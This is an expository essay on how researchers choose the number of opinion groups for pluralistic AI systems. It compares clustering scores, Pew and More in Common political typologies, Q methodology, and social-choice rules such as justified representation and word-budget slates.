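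The winning silhouettes averaged 0.38, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe as moderate separation with some overlap between neighbouring groups. In the ten-statement survey, a population made up entirely of group A also scored 0.38. The match is a coincidence, because the two scores are based on different distances, but the group A result shows that a score of this size doesn't prove there are distinct viewpoints. The data are also thin, since two people who each voted on ten of 50 statements at random would share only two on average. In addition, the best of 270 attempts will look somewhat better than a typical one.

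On the political questions, the number of groups ranged from 3 for trans rights to 19 for firing government workers, with an average of 9.6. Nineteen groups among 60 people is about three people per group. Polis would have returned at most five groups for any of these questions, and the large difference is partly due to that limit, which somebody chose.

### How the partition changes a model's score

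In OvertonBench, a model covers a group if the group's members give its answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The table gives some of the coverage scores, first unweighted and then weighted by group size.

| Question | Groups found | Model | Share of groups covered | Share of respondents in covered groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 6 | o4-mini | 0.333 | 0.661 |
| Climate policy | 4 | o4-mini | 0.250 | 0.803 |
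| Climate policy | 4 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | o4-mini | 0.385 | 0.869 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.154 | 0.820 |

On gun control, o4-mini covered two of the six groups, the 61% of respondents who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who held a mixed position. The other seven models covered none. If the clustering had split the 61% into two groups that both still felt represented, o4-mini's unweighted score would have risen from 2/6 (0.33) to 3/7 (0.43), although neither its answer nor anyone's opinion had changed. Its weighted score would have stayed at 0.66. If the clustering had instead merged the five smaller groups into one that didn't feel represented, o4-mini would have scored 0.5 unweighted and 0.61 weighted.

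The climate question shows how much the weighting matters. o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each covered one of the four groups and received the same unweighted score, but o4-mini's group held 80% of respondents and DeepSeek R1's held 5%. Across the political questions, weighting moved DeepSeek R1 from second to seventh of the eight models.

Very small groups have a large influence on the unweighted score. On conversion therapy, o4-mini covered three more groups than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored more than twice as high, but their weighted scores differ by 0.049, which is three people in a sample of this size. On universal basic income, three models scored one-sixth by covering a group that contained one of the 60 respondents (1.7%). Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced the weighted score partly because of such rare views. But weighting gives the majority an advantage again. A model that satisfied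 only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the ranking of models was fairly stable at rating thresholds between 3.6 and 4, but they kept the partition fixed. Varying the number of groups would be a better test of whether the rankings can be trusted.

The researchers' main evidence for the partition is how people voted. People approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements written by people outside it, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. This is good evidence that the groups differ in substance, but it isn't independent, because the same votes formed the groups. The 49% approval also suggests that many neighbouring groups share a broad stance. The researchers suggest this too, and read it as a sign that the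 method can separate views that differ only slightly.

The check can't determine K, because both a coarse and a fine partition can pass it. In the ten-statement survey, two people from the same group agree on about 80% of statements when there are two groups and 82% when there are three. Two people from different groups agree on 21% with two groups and 25% with three. Both partitions look convincing, and these figures give no reason to prefer the one that includes C.

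### When researchers overrule the index

Some researchers have rejected the best-scoring partition. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, trained one language model for each group of annotators who had labelled tweets as sexist or not. They grouped annotators by how often each person answered "yes", how often that person agreed with the majority, and how evenly the person's answers were divided between "yes" and "no". For 348 English annotators, the silhouette was highest with three groups. For 390 Spanish annotators, they chose three groups even though the silhouette was 0.349 with three, compared with 0.465 with two and 0.355 with four.

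The two-group solution put people who labelled 7% of tweets as sexist in the same group as people who labelled 89%, and one model can't imitate both. This happened partly because the third number measures only how unevenly a person's answers are divided, so it is the same for someone who says "yes" 20% of the time and someone who says it 80% of the time. Moving to three groups cut the average difference between an annotator's "yes" rate and their group's rate from 0.099 to 0.059. A fourth group would have left two groups with almost the same rate.

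This argument is sound because each model has to represent everyone in its group, so the spread within a group matters more than its distance from other groups. But Mohammadi and colleagues also mention that three groups matched their English set-up, which is unrelated to how Spanish annotators see sexism. The design also favours an odd number of groups, since the models decide by majority vote and two models could tie.

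Others have kept the K that the index selected and explained away its poor score. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports testing two to six groups among 60 simulated raters and selecting three, with a silhouette of only 0.199. The researchers attribute the low value to the groups' differing in style rather than meaning. They could defend three because they had built three groups into the simulation. The match between the clusters and the true groups was 0.443, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the method found the right number of groups but put many raters in the wrong ones. With real annotators, nobody would have known that the number was right or that many raters were misplaced, and a silhouette of 0.199 would have been hard to tell from no structure.

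Researchers may also set a result aside because a group is too small. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) studied 2,714 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Study and linked those who gave similar answers to eight political questions. They then removed the links that bridged different parts of the network until it split in two. The first split separated 41 people from the other 2,673. Their rule is to split the larger group again if the smaller one is less than 5% of its size. The second split produced groups of 1,818 and 855, which corresponded mostly to Democrats and Republicans. This division is more useful for studying polarisation, but it is also the one the researchers expected, and it leaves out the 41 people the method separated first.

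### Different purposes, different groups

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that a population need not have a single correct partition. If he is right, these overrides aren't necessarily lapses in rigour. In one of his examples, an analyst can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact, and each definition divides the same society differently. The data don't determine which definition to use, but they constrain what the analyst can find once it is chosen, so none of these divisions is arbitrary.

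Hennig distinguishes realist clustering, which aims to discover groups that exist independently of the analysis, from constructive clustering, which divides people up for a practical purpose whether or not there are gaps between them. Clothing sizes are constructive, since small, medium and large are useful even though bodies vary continuously. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) lists 13 traits that an analyst might want in clusters, including closeness within groups, separation between them, stability, similar sizes and a low number of groups. Some of these conflict. Making groups similar in size, for instance, puts unusual people in groups that are far from them, and k-means tends to produce groups of similar size.

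The silhouette combines closeness and separation in one number, so you can't tell from a score which of them produced it. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) reports such traits separately so that readers can see what each partition achieves. For group C, closeness is best with three groups and separation is best with two, so an analyst who saw both figures would know there was a choice to make.

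Different uses of pluralistic AI need groups with different properties. A developer who trains one reward model per group needs each group to have enough members to learn from, and those members to be close to the group's average. Separation between groups hardly matters, so this can work even when opinion is a continuum. A consultation tool needs few enough groups for participants to understand. An Overton-pluralistic model, which should state every reasonable view, needs to include a distinct position even if it lies close to a more popular one. The silhouette suits this last purpose badly because it penalises a group for being close to a larger one. OvertonBench partly avoids this problem by allowing up to 20 groups, but some groups then have only one member.

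If the number of groups depends on the purpose, analysts could pick a purpose that yields the number they wanted. Hennig argues that clustering becomes scientific through "transparent and open communication", not through a unique result. Researchers should state what kind of groups they need and why, so that others can object. Mohammadi and colleagues did this when they published the unfavorable silhouette result alongside the measures they preferred. This transparency lets a critic see that C's place depended on a preference for separation over closeness, but it doesn't give C's members any say in that preference.

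## Typologies from political science

Pollsters and political scientists were choosing the number of groups, K, for public use long before anyone needed it to train a language model. They usually produce a typology, a named set of political or moral types that researchers choose using both data and judgment. The researchers start with a clustering, name the groups, and publish them for readers who want to understand a country's politics. In doing so they commit themselves to the view that the groups mean something, which they would not do by reporting a good silhouette score alone.

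The names given to political groups can mislead. Pew Research Center calls 11% of American adults the "Pragmatic and Polite Right". Of these people, 56% are or lean Republican, and 37% are or lean Democratic. A chatbot that assumed from the name that members were Republican would be wrong about more than a third of them.

### How Pew builds its nine groups

Pew surveyed 10,357 adults in November 2025 for its latest typology. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) describes the procedure:

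1. Pew chose 30 questions about political values, after testing which ones fitted the data best and produced meaningful groups.
2. It filled in skipped answers with plausible ones, and did so ten times because any single guess is uncertain.
3. It put all the answers on comparable scales. On 12 questions with five options, it first widened the gaps on either side of the middle option.
4. It clustered the more engaged respondents around medoids. A medoid is the member of a group whose total distance to the other members is smallest, so each group has a real person's answers at its centre instead of an average.
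5. It compared solutions with different numbers of groups and settled on nine.
6. It placed the less engaged respondents in whichever group they most resembled.

The third step is reasonable for a study of political division, but it isn't neutral, because it affects which groups can emerge. Suppose the options run from 1, "very good for society", to 5, "very bad", and the analyst adds one point of distance on each side of the middle. The distance between "somewhat good" and "somewhat bad" doubles from 2 to 4, while the distance between "very good" and "somewhat good" stays at 1. This makes people on opposite sides of a question more likely to end up in different groups, and people who differ only in intensity more likely to end up together.

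The last step could hide a group like C, the tenth of people in the ten-statement survey who side with B on eight statements and with A on two. Suppose C's members are the ones who ignore politics. If the analyst leaves them out, only A and B are left to find, and they look clearer, with a mean silhouette of 0.78 compared with 0.74 when C is merged into B. The analyst then assigns C's members to B, the closer group, and publishes only A and B.

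Pew reports a similar effect in its own data. Less engaged Americans have less common patterns of attitudes, and leaving them out of the clustering sharpened the distinctions between groups. The typology still includes disengaged people, since the Tuned-Out Middle, 9% of adults, has exceptionally little interest in politics. But the groups best fit people who follow politics, and a developer who wants to represent everyone would import that bias by using them.

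Pew chose nine groups because they were cohesive, sufficiently distinct, large enough to analyse and "substantively meaningful". It gave no figures for these criteria. Using more groups makes each one more cohesive but usually smaller and less distinct, so someone had to decide how to balance the criteria.

### The judgment behind the number

Bradley Jones, who worked on the previous typology, described how that decision came about in an article for Pew Research Center (2021). He considered at least ten clustering algorithms and about 50 candidate questions, and looked at solutions with six to eleven groups. There were trillions of possible combinations.

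Jones tried to automate the search with a genetic algorithm. It began with random clusterings, kept the best, altered them slightly and repeated this for tens of thousands of rounds over a weekend. It scored each clustering by how well group membership predicted attitudes left out of the clustering, such as approval of President Biden and support for single-payer health care. The score averaged the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) results across these attitudes, with a penalty for uneven performance.

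The search "did not yield any workable solutions", although it identified questions that contributed little. Jones and his colleagues therefore chose the nine groups of 2021 themselves instead of using BIC to select them. They examined hundreds of clusterings, found that fixing one problem tended to create another, and argued over the options in many video calls before agreeing on one.

The team wanted a typology that represented the data accurately, reflected current politics and was accessible to readers, and it had to work as an online quiz. Accessibility and the quiz format both favour a modest number of groups, whatever the data look like. The team also wanted to understand divisions within each party, so it asked people who preferred smaller government whether they would eliminate most services or only trim them. Questions like this make it easier to find several kinds of Republican.

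Jones was reassured that almost all the clusterings resembled one another. Their similarity is a fair defence of the broad pattern, but much weaker support for choosing nine groups over eight or ten.

### Earlier Pew typologies

The first typology in the series, in 1987, had ten groups and used face-to-face interviews. The researchers used the telephone from 1994 to 2017 and have worked mostly online since 2021 (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026, *Appendix C*). The inputs also changed, and party was not always one of them. For the 2005 typology, Pew first set aside "Bystanders", people who paid little attention to politics and seldom voted, then clustered everyone else by nine scales of values, their party and their self-described ideology (Mystery Pollster, 2005). Pew Research Center (2014) dropped party from the model. A Pew Research Center appendix that appears to belong to the 2017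 typology includes partisanship again, alongside 12 other items. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2021) lists 27 questions, including ratings of how warmly people felt towards each party.

| Year | Questions | Party as an input | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23 | No | 7 and Bystanders |
| 2017 | 12 | Yes | 8 and Bystanders |
| 2021 | 27 | Ratings of both parties | 9 |
| 2026 | 30 | No | 9 |

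Including party affiliation in a typology tends to group supporters of the same party together, which makes groups that cross party lines harder to find. Even so, some types recur. In a question-and-answer page about one of its typologies, Pew Research Center notes that it has nearly always found two strongly conservative groups, often a consistently liberal one, and usually one or two groups under financial pressure. This recurrence is better evidence of real structure than the similar number of groups across typologies, which partly reflects the range of numbers that analysts were willing to consider.

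The size of each type also depends on whom the analyst counts. In Pew Research Center's (2017) typology, Core Conservatives and Solid Liberals together made up 29% of the public but 45% of the politically engaged. A developer who weights types by size would have to choose which population to use.

### More in Common's segments

More in Common, an organisation that works against polarisation, used group size to limit the number of groups in advance. Its study *Hidden Tribes* (Hawkins, Yudkin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 8,000 Americans and grouped them by core beliefs, such as how threatening the world seems and how children should behave. The grouping left out party, demographics and current political issues. The study used hierarchical clustering, which starts with individuals and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, so an analyst can stop at any number.

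Hawkins and colleagues required at least about 500 people per group because each respondent answered only one of four sections on particular issues, which left about 125 people per section to analyse. They also wanted at most about 2,000 people per group, so that each group had identifiable characteristics. With 8,000 respondents, these limits allow between four and 16 groups. The researchers chose seven. The smallest, Devoted Conservatives, made up 6% of the population and the largest, the Politically Disengaged, 26%, so both were close to the limits.

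In the ten-statement survey, the rule would protect C, which would have 800 members. But A would have 4,800 and B 2,400, so the analyst would have to split A into at least three groups and B into at least two, although the members of each original group share an underlying view. The minimum group size works like an electoral threshold, and the maximum forces the analyst to draw distinctions that may not exist.

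More in Common acknowledges that there is "no definitive 'correct' number". It argues that more than seven groups would have been hard to tell apart, and that fewer would have grouped people who were too different. The report also merges four of the seven tribes, 67% of the population, into an "Exhausted Majority" that is tired of political conflict, and calls the other three the "Wings". The seven tribes show how varied Americans are, while merging them supports the organisation's message that most Americans want compromise.

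Hawkins and colleagues defend the tribes partly because they predict people's views well. On several issues, the two most ideological tribes differ more than "strong Democrats" and "strong Republicans" do. This comparison favours the tribes, because those two contain only the outermost 14% of the population, while the party categories are much broader. A fairer test would compare all seven tribes with an equally fine division by party and ideology, measuring how well each predicts the views of new respondents.

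### Viewpoints in Q methodology

Q methodology counts viewpoints without measuring how many people hold them. The psychologist William Stephenson developed it in the 1930s. Participants rank a set of statements by how much they agree with them. The researcher then uses factor analysis to summarise the correlations between participants' rankings as a few patterns, called factors, and interprets each one as a viewpoint. Two or three people may be enough to define one.

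In most factor analysis, researchers decide how many factors to keep by their eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each factor accounts for. They commonly keep factors with eigenvalues above 1. In Q methodology, a factor's eigenvalue depends heavily on whom the researcher invites. If m people's rankings correlate at r with one another and at zero with everyone else's, their factor has an eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)r. When r is 0.5, the eigenvalue is 2 with three such people and 5.5 with ten, although the viewpoint is the same.

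*Loadings based factor retention criteria and some new alternatives* (2016) argues that eigenvalues are of limited use here because participants aren't a random sample and a viewpoint is no less interesting when fewer people share it. It favors checking whether any participant's ranking is missing from the final set of factors. Researchers disagree about how far to take this. *Retention criteria* quotes Bob Braswell's argument that rules against keeping too many factors guard against mistaking noise for a viewpoint, while Q researchers almost always face the opposite problem. It disputes part of this, arguing that noise is a real danger when a factor rests on two people, but that interviewing them can help show whether they share a coherent view.

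For an Overton-pluralistic model, this approach has a clear advantage over Pew's because a researcher who invited a few members of C could find their combination of views without 545 respondents. But someone has to know to invite them, and the result can't show whether C is a tenth of the population or a thousandth. The researcher also influences the result in other ways. Participants often supply the statements, but *Evaluation of Environmental Policy with Q Methodology* points out that the researcher still selects among them and chooses the analysis.

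### The effective number of parties

Political scientists also have a formula for counting parties of unequal size. The effective number of parties is

N = 1 / Σ p_i²

where p_i is party i's share of votes or seats. With equal parties, N is simply how many there are, and smaller parties add less. In the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump won 49.8% of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3%, which gives an effective number of about 2.1.

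The same formula works for groups of people. For A, B and C, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so N is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. If the analyst merges B and C, N falls to 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If the analyst splits A into two equal halves, N rises to about 3.6, although nobody's opinion has changed. Pew's nine groups give an effective number of about 8.4, while Pew's division of the same respondents into left, middle and right gives about 2.4.

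The formula therefore can't determine K, because it requires an existing partition. Elections supply one, since voters choose between existing parties, but the electoral system influences how many parties survive. Linker (2026), in *American Snapshot—2026*, treats Pew's groups as potential fault lines that a multiparty system might bring out, though not necessarily as nine parties. Counting parties would give a country's voters fewer viewpoints simply because its voting rules discourage small parties.

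### Whether political types exist

A typology is most useful if knowing some of a person's opinions lets you predict the rest. In a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's opinions aren't connected in this way. In interviews from 1956, only about one American in eight judged parties and candidates in ideological or near-ideological terms. When interviewers asked the same people the same questions again over the next four years, many switched sides in ways that looked more like guessing than a change of mind.

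If Converse was right, many people have no type, but a clustering method will still assign them one. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague survey questions. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that averages over many questions on a subject are far more stable than answers to any one. This supports the idea that people have real opinions, but it doesn't show that they fall into types, because an average places someone on a scale that may have no natural divisions.

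Correlations between answers can't settle this. Suppose there are two types, with shares π and 1 − π, and that d_i is the difference between their chances of saying "yes" to statement i. If answers are independent within each type, the covariance between statements i and j is

π(1 − π) d_i d_j

A model that places everyone on one continuous scale, with no types, gives a covariance of λ_i λ_j, where λ_i measures how strongly statement i depends on a person's position. Setting each λ_i to √(π(1 − π)) d_i makes this formula identical to the one for two types. To tell types from a scale, the analyst needs other evidence, such as finding few people between the groups.

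Pew's groups on the left illustrate the difficulty:

| Group | Violent crime is a very big problem | People have little or no control over their financial success |
|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 18% | 81% |
| Loyal Liberals | 19% | 33% |
| Left-Out Left | 43% | 65% |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 53% | 29% |

A single scale from moderate to progressive doesn't fit both columns. Loyal Liberals resemble Leftward Progressives on crime but resemble the Order and Opportunity Left on financial success. This is a good argument against treating Democrats as one viewpoint. But two continuous scales, one for each question, could produce the same four averages, so the pattern doesn't show four distinct kinds of people.

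Recent work suggests that Americans' opinions on different issues are more closely connected than they used to be. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) divided American survey respondents into two groups by their views on 14 issues. Between 1988 and 2024, the average distance between the groups grew from 0.22 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost all the increase between 2008 and 2020. In 1988, people with generally right-wing views weren't necessarily more restrictive on abortion, but by 2024 they usually were.

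This weakens Converse's description as an account of Americans today, but it doesn't establish that there are two types. Young and colleagues fixed K, the number of groups, at 2 because they define polarisation as division into two opposites. The two halves of a continuum would also move apart if views on different issues became more closely correlated along it. Young and colleagues warn that k-means puts everyone in a group, although many people, "perhaps even most", may belong to neither.

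In their international data, which covered 114 surveys in 57 countries, the effective number of parties had no significant relationship with the distance between the two opinion groups, the spread within them or how equal they were in size. Every country had exactly two groups by design, so the study can't show whether countries with more parties have more distinct viewpoints. But it does suggest that a developer shouldn't use the number of parties to measure how divided a public is.

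### Using a typology in an AI model

A developer could adopt Pew's nine groups instead of clustering annotators. The main advantage is that people can understand and criticise the result. Each group has a name, a published profile and known answers to specific survey questions, and users can take a 24-question quiz to find their own. Someone who objects to the "Left-Out Left" can say what is wrong with it, which is much harder with an unnamed cluster of annotators. Pew also chose the number of groups without reference to any AI product. A developer could still pick whichever it prefers of typologies with seven and nine groups, but it would have less freedom than one that runs hundreds of clusterings in private.

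A typology can also reveal positions that a "for or against" question hides. In three of Pew's groups, all on the right, most people consider secure borders very or extremely important and support a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants. In three others, including the Order and Opportunity Left, most people consider secure borders that important, but few support the deportation effort. In the remaining three, fewer than half consider secure borders that important, and almost nobody supports the deportation effort. An AI answer that covered only two sides would probably leave out people who want secure borders but not the deportation effort.

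But the nine types take only three positions here. The number of types in a country can differ from the number of views on a particular question, and a model that gave every type its own paragraph would repeat itself. It could also misrepresent the people within a type. The Unconventional Right split 51 to 49 on whether to support the deportations, so any single answer on their behalf would be wrong for about half of them.

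Typologies are also specific to particular countries. More in Common's *Shattered Britain* (2025) divides the public into seven segments but leaves out Northern Ireland, because divisions between unionists and nationalists there don't fit a UK-wide scheme. A chatbot that used these segments across the UK would lack a suitable viewpoint for many users in Belfast, and Pew's American types wouldn't suit them any better.

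Typologies also go out of date. More in Common published seven British segments in 2020. When it revised them five years later, it added questions about conspiracy theories and the desire for radical change, and the groups shifted. The 2020 segment called Loyal Nationals largely divided into Rooted Patriots, who want to preserve institutions, and Dissenting Disruptors, who want to tear them down. Both public opinion and the questionnaire had changed, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Even a segment that keeps its name can cover different people. In the 2024 election, Labour led by 13 points among "Established Liberals" as the old version defined them, while the new version's Established Liberals narrowly voted Conservative. A steerable model told to answer as an Established Liberal would need to know which version the user meant.

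Researchers build typologies to describe the public, but an AI model has to respond to individuals. Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology* (2026) explains that its political typology quiz matches people to the group with the closest typical answers and ignores how strongly they feel about each issue. Someone who cares most about abortion may be placed in a group that disagrees with them on it, because they match that group on most other questions. That is acceptable in a quiz, but a model that used that group's views to represent this person would misstate their position on the issue they care about most.

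Some organisations also use typologies to persuade. Climate Outreach's *Seven segments* presents the British segments as a way to tell climate stories that resonate with people's values. A model that can answer from each segment's perspective could also tailor arguments to that segment, which users might not want from a system meant to represent them.

Pew's description of what a group believes doesn't establish which AI answers its members would accept. A developer could ask people to take the quiz and rate a range of AI answers, then check whether the nine types predict new ratings better than party alone. If they don't, the extra types may still be useful for describing the electorate, but they would be a poor basis for nine reward models.

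## Group size as a claim to representation

Using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, a developer can choose K, the number of statements an answer can hold, without first finding out how many groups a population contains. The developer then asks which sets of people are large enough to deserve a statement. The result is a slate, a short list of statements that together are meant to represent the population. Parliaments work in roughly this way. A country decides how many seats to have without first counting its viewpoints, and the number of seats affects how much support a party needs to win one.

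### Justified representation

The simplest way to fill a slate is to let people approve or reject each statement and pick the K statements with the most approvals. In the ten-statement survey, group A has 60 of the 100 people, so different versions of A's view could take every place. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that if 51% of voters approve the same K candidates, the other 49% may get nobody they approve. For n people and K places, their remedy starts from a quota of n/K people per place, so n/K people who agree on a candidate have a claim to a place.

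A slate W provides justified representation if there is no set S of people such that

- S has at least n/K members,
- everyone in S approves some statement in common, and
- nobody in S approves any statement in W.

A simple procedure always finds such a slate. It picks the statement that the most people approve, sets those people aside, and repeats with the rest for K rounds. Suppose n/K people who all approve the same statement remained at the end. Every round must then have set aside at least n/K people, because otherwise the procedure would have picked their statement. But K rounds of at least n/K people would have set everyone aside, so no such group can remain.

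The definition covers every possible set of people, so it doesn't require dividing them into groups first. For example, groups B and C together have 40 members who mostly answer "no" to statements 1–8. They can jointly claim a statement expressing that position, whether an analyst would count them as one group or two.

To see the effect of K, suppose each person approves a full statement of their own group's view and rejects the other two groups' statements. The table also gives the smaller Droop quota, which is n/(K + 1) rounded down, plus 1.

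| Statements (K) | People needed under n/K | Groups with a claim | People needed under Droop | Groups with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | 51 | A |
| 3 | 34 | A | 26 | A, B |
| 5 | 20 | A, B | 17 | A, B |
| 10 | 10 | A, B, C | 10 | A, B, C |

With five statements, C's ten members make up half a quota, too few to claim a statement of their own. With nine statements they fall just short of a quota, and with ten they meet it. The number of statements, K, therefore sets the size of the smallest minority guaranteed representation, which is 1/K of the population.

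The Droop quota is the smallest whole number of people that K + 1 separate groups couldn't all reach, so there are never more claims than places. Countries including Australia, Ireland and Malta use it in elections where voters rank candidates. Casey and Elkind (2025) study it in *Justified Representation* and note that n/K is very weak when K is small. With one place, n/K protects only a view that everybody shares, while the Droop quota protects a majority. So for short answers, the formula matters as well as K. B needs four statements to be sure of a place under n/K but only three under Droop, while C needs ten under either.

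Sample size matters less for a quota than for BIC, because a quota is a share of the sample and polling more people doesn't lower it. But chance still affects whether a group close to the quota meets it. If C is exactly 10% of the population and the developer draws 100 people at random, C will have the ten members it needs in about 55% of samples.

Justified representation is a weak requirement. With five places, one statement of A's view and four versions of B's would satisfy it, because every member of A approves something on the slate. A would get a fifth of the space despite being 60% of the population. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out that this rule and several stricter ones count a group as represented once a single member is. With ten statements, if one member of C approved one of B's, the other nine would be too few to claim a statement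 of their own.

A weak requirement can at least be met without giving up much else. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) considers a platform that picks its top comments by a score such as civility. In tests on comments about campus protests, requiring justified representation made the selection significantly more representative without reducing the other measures of conversational quality.

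### Balanced justified representation

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger rule in *Generative Social Choice*. They treat each statement as a whole viewpoint, and people rate how fully it captures their own. Each person is then matched to one statement, and each statement to n/K people, give or take rounding. A slate satisfies balanced justified representation if some matching of this kind leaves no set S of at least n/K people, statement α and rating θ for which

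- everyone in S rates α at θ or higher, and
- everyone in S rates their own matched statement below θ.

The statement α can be anything that someone might write, whether or not it is on the slate.

This rule excludes the slate with one statement for A and four for B. Only 20 members of A could be matched to A's statement, and the other 40 would all prefer it to the statements they got. Under the rule, A gets three of the five statements and B gets one, which leaves ten members of B and ten of C to share the fifth. The rule doesn't determine whether that statement gives B's view, C's view or what they have in common, because neither set of ten reaches the quota of 20. With ten statements, the groups can be represented in exact proportion to their size, with six for A, three for B and one for C.

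If A split in two, each half would hold three of the ten places, so A's total would stay at six. Splitting would increase A's influence if every group had equal weight.

### Writing the slate

Fish and colleagues wanted to choose from all possible statements instead of a list that participants had written. They use a language model for two jobs, predicting how a given person would rate a statement and writing a statement for a set of people. With 100 people and five places, their algorithm works as follows:

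1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible. In other words, find 20 people and a statement such that the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Match it to the 20 remaining people who rate it highest, and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would always satisfy the balanced rule. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher. When the algorithm first removes one of them, all 20 were still there at the start of that round, so their shared statement was available. The algorithm chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, so the person it removed rates that statement at θ or higher.

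In the ten-statement survey, the last round would begin with ten members of B and ten of C. The algorithm has to please the least satisfied of all 20, so its output would probably say "no" to statements 1–8 and leave out statements 9 and 10. C's members would agree with all of that output, but it would omit the only thing that distinguishes them from B.

The language model, GPT-4o, predicted ratings with an average error of 0.93 on a seven-level scale, though it put pairs of unequal ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was also bad at picking out like-minded people, so Fish and colleagues used clustering to propose sets of people, had the model write a statement for each set, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. The quota still determines how many people a statement must satisfy.

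### The two pilots

Fish, Gölz and colleagues ran the first pilot in November 2023, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and report it in an earlier version of the paper. They asked 100 Americans for their views in free text and generated five statements. 100 other people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement so that the total rating was as high as possible. Of these 100 raters, 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

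Four of the five statements made much the same demands, for privacy and user control over personal data, and the fifth was about truthfulness. A slate of five statements can therefore contain fewer than five viewpoints. This is acceptable under proportional representation, because a view that most people share should fill most of the slate. But an Overton-pluralistic model should state every reasonable view, and the repeated statements use up space that could have gone to rarer views.

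The second pilot, in August 2024, was on abortion, about which Americans disagree far more. Fish and colleagues again used one sample of 100 to generate five statements and another to rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth combined discomfort about abortion with support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers compared this slate with one that GPT-4o wrote in a single step from everyone's answers.

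| People who said their statement captured their view | Algorithm's slate | Single-step slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

These are good results, and the people who gave the ratings did not help generate the statements. But the researchers used the same ratings to match people to statements and to score the match, which inflates both slates' scores. The algorithm also leads by only a small margin. Its main advantage over a single prompt is that anyone can check its output against a stated rule.

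Fish and colleagues made a partial check of this kind by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a shared complaint about the algorithm's slate had five members, who all gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in every case. For the single-step slate, the largest such group had nine. Both are well below the quota of 20, so this check found no violation. The five people in 100 who wanted a total ban had no claim to representation because the researchers had asked for five statements, which set the quota at 20. If they had asked for 20 statements, the quota would have been five.

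### A budget of words

Fixing the number of statements does not limit their length, and it makes no allowance for views that take more words to explain. A sequel also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces K with a word budget for the whole slate. Each person controls an equal share, so with B words and n people, a statement of c words needs the support of at least cn/B people, rounded up.

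Boehmer and colleagues explain why each view's space should be proportional to its support with an example of ten people, nine of whom hold a view while one rejects it. In the example, two statements of equal length, one for each side, would satisfy everyone completely. This pair meets the budget version of plain justified representation, since everyone has a statement they like. But Boehmer and colleagues call it potentially "highly misleading", because a reader would take a nine-to-one split for an even one. Their balanced version gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words, or 90 words of a 100-word answer.

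Equal space misleads readers only if they take it as a sign of support. An answer could give each side 50 words and say that nine people in ten hold the first view, so readers would learn both the arguments and the numbers. A dissenting view may also be harder to explain than a familiar one, and the ten words it would get under the proportional rule are seldom enough. The rule works better for summarizing what a population thinks than for explaining a disagreement.

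The word budget also reduces the effect of a fixed K but doesn't remove it. With 100 words, A controls 60, B 30 and C 10. If it takes 20 words to say "no to the first eight, yes to the last two", C's share is too small for its own statement until the budget reaches 200. The size of the smallest protected minority now depends on the length of the answer and on how briefly someone can state that minority's view.

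The new algorithm starts at the highest level of approval and asks the language model for statements of various lengths. When a statement has enough supporters for its length, the algorithm adds it and removes as many supporters as that length requires. When no statement qualifies, it lowers the level of approval and tries again. Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how the model's mistakes affect representation. If the model always finds statements with only 80% of the support that the best one would have, a group must be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the normal size to be sure of representation. Minorities therefore need more members when the model is less capable, even if the budget stays the same.

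They built a version called PROSE and tested it on four sets of texts. Three contained 80 drug reviews each, with a limit of 160 words, or two words per person. The fourth contained comments by 41 people on how to improve the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their matched statement, and the percentage of 100 test statements that a large enough group would have preferred, where lower is better.

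| Method | Birth control, balanced ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
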